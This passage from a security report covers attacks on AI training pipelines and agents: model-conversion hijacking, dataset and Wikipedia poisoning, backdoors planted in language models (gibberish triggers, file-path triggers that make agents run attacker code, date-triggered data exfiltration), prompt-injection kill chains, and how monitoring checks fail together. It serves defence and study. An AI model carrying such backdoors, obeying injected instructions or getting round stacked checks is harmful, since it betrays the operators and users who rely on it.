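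In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer found another route to the weights, through a Hugging Face service meant to make models safer. The service converted models from weight formats that can run code to one that can't, and an official bot then proposed the converted file to the model's owner. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the service had to open each file to convert it, so a malicious model could take over the machine doing the conversion. An attacker could then have stolen the bot's token and proposed changes to any model on the site, or altered other people's models during conversion.

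HiddenLayer confirmed that its code ran on the service and could contact an outside server. It didn't take the token, and it tested a lasting takeover only on its own imitation of the service.

Owners still had to accept the bot's proposals, but they usually did. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, some of which Google and Microsoft had accepted. The only outside change accepted into one Google image model, which had been downloaded 3.8 million times in the previous month, came from the bot. The bot's name showed only which account had sent the file, but owners treated it as proof that the file contained the same model. They could have checked by using a program to compare the numbers in the two files, which a person can't do by reading them. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in Google's model. It warned Hugging Face before publishing, but doesn't say what the site changed in response.

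Neither study altered a model that people were using. Other experiments suggest that altering one would have been the easier part. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, written by Mada for the security company AISLE, describes planting backdoors in five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The backdoors were meant to make a model insert malicious code when it worked on particular software projects. Mada calls the method "alarmingly simple and reliable", whatever the model's architecture. He also thinks it would work on virtually any model, though five examples can't prove that.

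Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a version of the Qwen model that behaved normally until someone asked it to summarise the day's meetings. It then generated instructions for the surrounding software to collect passwords and the session's transcript and send them to an outside address. In both demonstrations, the experimenters controlled the training completely. An attacker who can only add text to someone else's training data has a harder task.

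### Web pages that change after someone has listed them

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can alter the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could do so and found two weaknesses in how researchers share large datasets.

For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, and each user downloads the images separately. The owner of an address can replace the image after the maintainer has seen it. If the owner stops paying for the domain name, it expires, and anyone can buy it and do the same. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

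| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

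In 2023, an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for a year. Even a new dataset can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of the domains hosting its images had expired before anyone could download it.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images from these domains, and tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy mislabeled a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a similar test, they got a safety filter to flag a harmless picture as obscene more than 90% of the time. They had therefore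 shown that an attacker could poison the data used to train image models and that such poisoning could change a model's behavior, but they never carried out the full attack outside their laboratory.

The other weakness concerns Wikipedia, which most language models learn from. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia asks developers to train on periodic copies, known as snapshots, and any edit present when a snapshot is made stays in it permanently. The English snapshots started on fixed dates and went through the articles in a fixed order, so an outsider could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour.

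A malicious edit must be made before the snapshot copies the article, but late enough that volunteers don't remove it first. Carlini and colleagues multiplied the chances of meeting these two conditions, averaged the result over all articles, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

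Maintainers of six of the image datasets have since published a hash for each image, and the most popular download program can now check them. But checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. The rest of the online images had changed, for example because a website had resized them. A developer who enforces the check therefore loses most of the dataset. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their paper still had no hashes.

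For Wikipedia, they suggested taking articles in random order over a longer period. If volunteers need 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the snapshot takes 24 hours, a randomly timed edit would fail on about 90% of articles:

1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90

Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikimedia changed its procedure.

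Neither defence helps with a page that was malicious from the start. A general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare with and no editor to remove bad text. The damage then depends largely on how many such pages an attacker needs.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to express that amount as a percentage. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled perhaps 0.1% of the huge collection of text used in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Larger models need more text, so at a fixed percentage an attacker would have to control more text as models grew.

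*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text. They wanted the models to write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, then the trigger, then random tokens.

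They measured gibberish by *perplexity*. If a text has N tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers compared each model's continuations of 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

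The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table compares this with the number of documents an attacker would need if 0.1% of the training text were the requirement:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
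| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, a fixed count reduces the attacker's work by a factor of about 600. It also means that growth in training data helps the attacker. If a developer's crawler collects one in 100 of the pages an attacker publishes, the attacker needs to publish about 25,000 pages, however large the model is. A developer who wants more text has to collect more of the web, and will probably pick up a larger share of the attacker's pages.

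Anthropic, in its own account of the study, plays down the benefit to attackers. It argues that their main difficulty was always getting any page into the training data, since someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer. However, one long page may work less well than several shorter ones. In a further experiment, poison packed densely into each training step was less effective than the same amount spread over more steps. Anthropic is still right that 250 documents are useless if the developer's filters remove them. The study did not test whether poisoned documents would get past such filters, because it put them directly into the training data.

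The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They found it again in *fine-tuning*, the later training on a smaller set of examples that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In that experiment, a backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

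### Why gibberish is easier than control

Gibberish is an unusually easy goal because any nonsense the model writes when the trigger appears counts as success. But a shop whose assistant suddenly wrote gibberish would switch it off the same day. A competitor who wanted the furniture shop's assistant to approve false refunds would have a harder task. The model would have to produce one particular decision in conversations that all differ, while looking normal to the staff.

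Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning might weaken or remove such a backdoor. Training on clean data slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. They write that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, and Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the whole of training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

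The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of punctuation that never occurs in ordinary text, so an attacker has to plant it somewhere the agent will read, such as a support ticket. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. For each test prompt, the researchers ran the agent 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once.

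| Model size (parameters) | File path with the company's name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Scoring the best of 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on any one occasion. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

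1 − (1 − p)³²

A p of 8% is enough to give 93%. The average p could be higher, because some prompts may trigger the backdoor nearly every time and others never. The measure still makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against a company that uses the agent all day.

The clean training didn't remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. The rate had been low before that training, apparently because the model hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would therefore have seen little sign of the backdoor. Ordinary tests would not have revealed it either, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones and almost never issued the command without a trigger.

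The wording of the poison mattered. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, while others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine repair. With the file-path trigger, the largest model reached 92.7% after reading the prose but only 3.2% after reading the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model a belief, which later training does nothing to correct. The prose is also harder to filter because it looks like other technical writing.

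This is much stronger evidence of harmful control than the gibberish was, but it required far more poison, about 500,000 documents at the 0.1% rate. When the researchers trained a single model with 2,500 poisoned documents, using only the rare string, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, still counting the best of 32 attempts. The 92% figure and the lowest poisoning rate appear in the same sentence of the paper's abstract, but they belong to different triggers. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a harmful action that survives all of training.

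The largest of these models is also small by current standards. Since the attack succeeded more often on larger models, Hu and colleagues expect even bigger ones to be at least as vulnerable, though they couldn't afford to test this. The planted command was a fixed string, and they leave open whether poisoning could teach a model to add a subtle flaw suited to each program it edits.

A fixed command is also easier to block. The agent has to issue it before any harm occurs, so software outside the model can refuse to run programs from unknown addresses, whatever the model learned in training. The furniture shop could similarly protect refunds by having ordinary code check each approval against the order record.

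### Poisoning the later stages

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data needs much less material. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught it to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but it still refused nearly all harmful requests without it. Companies usually write this data themselves or buy it from suppliers, so the attacker would need an insider, a stolen credential or a contractor's account.

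Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of clean data can help a few poisoned examples create a backdoor instead of drowning them out. In several of their experiments, a small set of poisoned examples failed to produce a backdoor alone but produced a reliable one when they added clean examples of the same task in the same format.

The reason is a form of underspecification. Suppose someone plants transcripts in which the shop's assistant approves every refund that mentions a non-existent product code. On their own, these transcripts fit both "approve all refunds" and "approve refunds that mention the code". The shop's genuine transcripts include rejected claims, none of which mentions the code. These rejections contradict the first rule, so the model learns the second, which is the one the attacker wanted.

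*SilentCall* (2026) reports a matching result at the other extreme. It describes agents fine-tuned to send private data out through an extra tool call whenever the system date fell in 2026, while giving the user the usual answer. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents sent the data even when the date was outside 2026. Such a model would be easier to catch because it would misbehave in ordinary tests.

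These findings also suggest that the fixed count may not hold for every attack. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, and each request without it was followed by a refusal. This gave the models a clear contrast to learn from. An attacker whose poisoned examples have no such counterpart in the clean data might need more of them, or might fail with any number. Clarke and colleagues conclude that defenders who check examples one at a time can underestimate what a model will learn from a dataset.

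### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

If a company can't trust its data, it can examine the model. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft, tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger from the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did less well with backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and found a working trigger in most but not all of six such models.

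Thirteen clean models are too few to measure the scanner's false alarm rate. Even if the rate were 20%, the scanner would have a 5% chance of passing all 13. The rate matters to a site such as Hugging Face, where most models are presumably clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models but also flags 1% of clean ones. It would raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 models, and about one would be correct. Someone would have to investigate the others, and the scanner doesn't guarantee that the models it passes are clean.

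Other methods look only for clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats an abusive sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions were phrases about deploying software. None set off the behaviour, but they would help an investigator decide what to try next. It's unclear how an investigator would recognise a useful clue if the trigger were as ordinary as a file path.

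Probes of a model's internal activity can warn that a backdoored model is about to misbehave, even if no one knows the trigger. In controlled experiments, they distinguished the moments before misbehavior from normal ones almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves and knew which moments to score. A company examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that knowledge to check the probes' warnings against.

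### Whether anyone has done it

The known cases each cover part of the chain. Lasso had write access to important models and datasets, the March 2026 thefts exposed credentials at thousands of organisations, and Hu's team carried a harmful backdoor from pretraining to a working agent. But no public incident described in these sources goes all the way from an intrusion, through access to training data or weights, to a poisoned model in production.

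Criminals use model repositories, but the clearest case involved ordinary malware. HiddenLayer found a project on Hugging Face that imitated a legitimate privacy tool and had received over 200,000 downloads in a day. Its instructions were to run a script that appeared to load a model while it fetched malicious commands. The attackers did not need to alter any weights. Around the time of HiddenLayer's earlier study, Hugging Face usually flagged suspicious models but left them available, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a newsletter article about the site.

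The absence of reported poisoning is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view attacks in two datasets and found none. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed since its release, nearly all presumably for innocent reasons. The researchers could examine only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with altered images. They could easily have missed an attack on 1,000 images, which was enough in their own experiment.

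The lack of public reports is more reassuring if a real case would probably have come to light. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% estimate that someone has poisoned a production model. If such a case would become public 90% of the time, hearing of none lowers the estimate to about 2%. If it would become public only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to 18%. The 10% figure seems more realistic for a well-made backdoor, because a poisoned model can pass every ordinary test, whereas McMahon noticed the altered LiteLLM because it crashed.

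There are also reasons to think poisoning is rare. After the second attack on LiteLLM, the thieves tested stolen cloud keys within hours. Someone who poisons a dataset may wait months for a developer to train and release a model, without knowing whether the data got past the filters or which products will use the result. Criminals who want money have quicker methods, but a state that wants lasting access to one company's systems might accept the delay, and would have good reason to choose a trigger that nobody else would type.

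## What the cases share and where they differ

No public case of data poisoning runs from an intrusion to a poisoned product, but attackers have completed some of the other chains. The seven cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the attacker had to map | What was ambiguous | What joined the steps | Evidence for the whole chain | Change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's video application | The servers behind the upload feature | A file that was both a video and a source of addresses to contact | A request from inside the company's network | Red-team demonstration, at least in part | Cutting the video component off from the network |
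| Cascade | The optional query enhancer and the memory holding the guardrail's copy of the message | Whether the enhancer was a security control, and which copy the guardrail had approved | A message that carried on after one component crashed | Calculation from separate measurements | Running the guardrail on a machine that strangers can't share |
| Models and rules with gaps | Inputs on which equally good models disagree | What the training data or the rules required | Nothing, since one input was enough | Experiments | Examples or decided cases that settle the disagreement |
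| Package and model names | Names that anyone could register | Whom a name referred to | An installer or service that fetched whatever the name pointed to | Real attack for torchtriton, demonstration for abandoned publishers, no proof for invented names | Reserving the name, or checking the hash of a genuine file |
| Cline | A cache that two automated jobs shared | Whether an issue's title was data or an instruction | Altered files in the cache, then a publishing token | Real release, with a probable but unproven route to the token | Keeping the cache away from the job that publishes |
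| Trivy and LiteLLM | Programs that run where companies keep credentials | Version tags that looked fixed | Stolen credentials | Real attack | Revoking all of Trivy's exposed credentials on 1 March |
| Poisoned data and weights | Expired web domains and writable model accounts | Whether an address still led to the content someone had checked | A training run that learned from altered text | Separate demonstrations of the parts | Checking hashes, or blocking the harmful action with ordinary code |

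In both real multi-step attacks, on Cline and LiteLLM, the attacker needed a stolen credential to publish the altered release. The laboratory chains relied on injected text or corrupted memory. A stolen token works until someone revokes it, while an injected instruction may fail, and each uncertain step lowers the chance that the whole attack succeeds. That gives attackers a reason to prefer credentials, though two attacks are too few to show that they usually do.

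The real attacks also depended least on how a model behaves. No model's behaviour mattered in the torchtriton or LiteLLM attacks, and in Cline's case a model probably did no more than install the first package. The cases that depend entirely on a model, such as backdoors and gaps in training, come from experiments. Attackers may find ordinary software easier to exploit, but investigators also find it easier to examine. A stolen token leads to a release that nobody at the company can account for, whereas a model that approves a false refund leaves an ordinary-looking transcript. Seven cases are too few to show which explanation matters more.

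Most of the ambiguities arose because two parties had clear but conflicting interpretations of the same thing. PyTorch's developers and the installer pip, for example, followed different rules for what "torchtriton" meant. An engineer can resolve a conflict like that with one decision. Ambiguity caused by gaps in a model's training is harder to resolve, because nobody can look up how the model will interpret an input before trying it. The LiteLLM attack needed very little ambiguity. The moved tags misled Trivy's users, but PyPI correctly treated the stolen token as valid and accepted the attackers' release.

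The victims often couldn't make the change that would have helped most. LiteLLM could have kept its scanner away from its credentials, but LiteLLM's users could only have pinned a version or waited before installing a new one. Similarly, someone who downloads an image dataset depends on its maintainer to publish hashes.

The last column of the table also relies on hindsight, since it's easy to name the missing control once an attack has revealed the route. Companies rarely publish accounts of attacks that failed at the first step. A larger collection of cases gives a better idea of whether attacks with many steps are common.

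### Thirty-six attacks that start with a prompt

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, analyse 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for attacks that now resemble malware, and they call the malicious inputs *promptware*. Their kill chain has seven stages, which might look like this at the furniture shop:

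| Stage | What happens | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's prompt | A search brings up a stranger's ticket |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | The assistant agrees to look up another customer's order |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text gets the model to find out what it can reach | The assistant lists its tools and files |
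| Persistence | The instructions outlast one conversation | The ticket stays in the document store |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | The assistant rereads a web page that the stranger updates |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | The assistant copies the instructions into emails that other assistants read |
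| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | The assistant sends the stranger a customer's address |

An attack can skip stages or combine them. Reconnaissance comes late in this scheme because it covers only information gathered through the injected text after it reaches the model. Only one of the 36 entries includes it, since attackers usually plan the route for a particular product beforehand. The scheme therefore leaves out most of the mapping in the seven cases, such as a search for unregistered package names. Automated attackers can also join steps. According to the evaluation organisation METR, agents that OpenAI was testing did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

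The entries reach these numbers of stages:

| Period | Entries | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 (58%) |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 15 (71%) |
| Whole period | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 (61%) |

The paper's abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, but its introduction reports at least 15. The paper's list of incidents contains 22 such attacks, which matches its summary by period. The figure of 15 covers only 2025 and January 2026.

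The average number of stages rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 after that. Nearly all the growth came between 2023 and 2024, but the 2023 average is based on only three entries. The share of attacks with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% after that, which is also a small change in absolute terms. At the later rate, 2024 would have had eight such attacks instead of seven.

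Most of the entries are researchers' demonstrations. The clearest exception is the theft of $47,000 in November 2024 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa. The attack had only three stages and succeeded on the 482nd attempt, when someone persuaded the agent to transfer the money.

A few people also produced much of the collection. According to the paper's references, 12 of the 36 entries come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, co-wrote the studies behind three of the nine entries with five stages. Researchers gain little by publishing another short attack on a kind of product that others have already broken, so published chains could grow longer even if criminals' attacks stayed the same.

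The products also changed over the period. Seven of the 21 latest entries concern coding assistants, many of which can run commands, while no earlier entry concerns a coding assistant. Planting instructions in a chatbot's long-term memory also became possible only once chatbots had such memory. These changes explain part of the growth but don't make it harmless, because adding memory and tools to an assistant makes longer attacks possible.

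The counts also depend on what the authors treat as a stage. They count four in EchoLeak, although the attacker only had to send one email. They class the email's wait in the inbox as persistence, and Copilot's mixing of outside emails with internal documents as privilege escalation. If text that merely sits in storage until a search retrieves it didn't count as persistence, the number of attacks with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17. Five of the 17 would be from 2024 and 12 from the later period, so the share of attacks with at least four stages would still rise between the two periods, from 42% to 57%.

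The scheme counts too few steps in other attacks because it covers only what happens through the prompt. Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker who gets a model to run code may begin a separate, conventional kill chain. The attack on Cline would score two or three stages, because the scheme leaves out the cache, the token and the release. The LiteLLM attack wouldn't appear at all. The collection is good evidence that recent products allow longer attacks through prompts, but weak evidence of how often criminals attempt them.

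### The MITRE ATLAS case studies

MITRE ATLAS covers a wider range of attacks. Its May 2026 release contained 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, up from 33 in the September 2025 release described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The number has probably risen again, because MITRE now publishes a release every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). The same article describes a project with 16 companies that helped produce more than 20 case studies, so part of the increase comes from a greater effort to collect attacks.

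The case studies come from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, as MITRE (2024) states. CyberDefenders, which trains security staff, describes them as real attacks on real systems, but the example that opens its own guide is an exercise. In 2020 Microsoft's red team sent enough queries to an internal model for allocating cloud resources to build a working copy of it. The team then found requests that the copy misjudged and used them to obtain resources that the real model should have refused.

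ATLAS groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, or aims an attacker has at different points in an attack. Fourteen come from MITRE ATT&CK. The other two cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by building a backdoor. The tactics fit the Cline and LiteLLM attacks well because they include entry through a supplier and credential theft. They also fit data poisoning, because ATLAS treats a poisoned dataset or a backdoored model as a way for an attacker to keep a foothold.

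Microsoft's video case belongs mostly in ATT&CK, because its steps exploited ordinary software. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends planning exercises with both catalogues, using ATLAS for steps that involve a model or agent and ATT&CK for the steps around them.

The tactics fit less well when harm doesn't require an attacker. None covers two conflicting rules, or the calendar agent that told a user's colleagues about a medical appointment. They also describe an attacker's goal, while the owner needs to know why the next component allowed it. For example, an analyst could correctly file the theft of Cline's token under "credential access" without noticing that two jobs shared a cache.

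The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of systems of agents and for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. Cunningham and Dotter say MITRE has expanded its material on agents. Relying on documented attacks makes ATLAS less useful to someone designing a new product, but more useful as evidence.

ATLAS grades that evidence one technique at a time. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A chain can consist entirely of "realized" techniques even if nobody has completed it, so the grades can't distinguish a calculated chain like Cascade's from a real one like LiteLLM's.

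MITRE (2026) came closer to analysing whole chains when it investigated the agent OpenClaw. It diagrammed the flow of attacks and looked for *chokepoints*, techniques that attackers rely on and that defenders might therefore block. At Cline and LiteLLM, the use of stored publishing credentials would be an obvious chokepoint.

### Removing connections, settling meanings and adding checks

An owner who has found a chokepoint can remove a connection, make a name or instruction unambiguous, or add a check.

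Removing a connection, as Microsoft's engineers did with FFmpeg, works even if nobody recognises the attack. How much usefulness is lost depends on whether anyone was using the connection. LiteLLM lost very little when it stopped its scanner from reading the publishing credentials, but an office assistant that can't read outside emails is much less useful.

Brodt and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their review of 21 kinds of defence. They classed only two as pure prevention: separating instructions from data, and running an agent's actions in an isolated environment. Both seriously restrict what the product can do. Removal also depends on a complete map, and Cline's developers had missed the cache.

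Making meanings unambiguous usually preserves more of the product's functions. It works best when a program can make an exact comparison, such as checking a file's hash against the expected one. Natural language doesn't allow such exact checks. A partial substitute is *plan-then-execute*, in which an agent chooses its tools from the user's request alone, before it reads anything from outside. Injected text then can't add a tool to the plan, but it can still affect a tool's inputs, such as the address on an email. A clear name also doesn't protect against someone who has stolen its owner's credentials. For example, the altered version of Cline came from Cline's real npm account.

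Checks are often the easiest defence to add, because a filter or an approval step may not require changes to the rest of the design. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*, and his co-authors recommend assuming that an injection will get in and concentrating on the stages that follow (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). This advice suits Cline, where an owner could separate the cache more reliably than anyone could teach a model to ignore malicious issue titles. However, the co-authors' own review found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance, so an owner who follows the advice will find fewer published methods for those stages than for the first two.

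### Why added checks can fail together

Adding a second check multiplies the miss rates only if the two checks fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The usual argument for adding checks assumes this when it concludes that two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would let through only 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses a common image from safety engineering to explain the problem, in which each protection is a slice of Swiss cheese and an accident happens when the holes line up.

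Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often this happens with checks on an agent's actions. One check was a set of 174 rules, each of which looked for a pattern in the text of a proposed action. The others were language models that judged the same text. Of the test actions, 560 were ones that the checks should have blocked:

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected to pass both if independent | Passed both |
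|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

When one of these models missed a dangerous action, the other missed it too about half the time. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent checks. If P is the share of actions that pass every check, and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, that number is:

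n = ln P / ln g

For the two models, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second model added roughly a third of what an independent check would have. The rules and the model together were equivalent to about two independent checks.

The models may have failed together because some actions are hard for anyone to judge. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the link between the models' errors, depending on the method, and can't tell whether the rest comes from similarities between the models. Either way, a second check is more useful if it works differently from the first.

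A check's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Yang added more rules to the rule set, which cut its own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter of two scoring methods. But the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that had got past any group of three models.

No attacker tried to evade the checks in Yang's study, so it has the same weakness as other fixed tests. On a set of actions from areas the rules weren't written for, the rules alone missed 52.9%. A real attacker also doesn't choose actions at random. Seven of the 560 actions got past both the rules and the model, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

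Checks that work in different ways can still fail together if they depend on the same credential or machine. Suppose the furniture shop signs each release in its build pipeline and requires two engineers to approve it. If one account can read both engineers' tokens and change the pipeline, an attacker who takes over that account gets past both the approvals and the signature.

A simple model shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose a theft that disables every check happens in a share c of attacks. In the remaining attacks, k checks fail independently, and each misses a share m. The overall miss rate is:

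c + (1 − c) × mᵏ

If c is 2% and m is 10%, two checks miss about 3.0% of attacks and three miss about 2.1%. More checks cannot bring the rate below 2%, but the owner can lower that limit by reducing c, for example by storing the two engineers' tokens where no single account can reach both.
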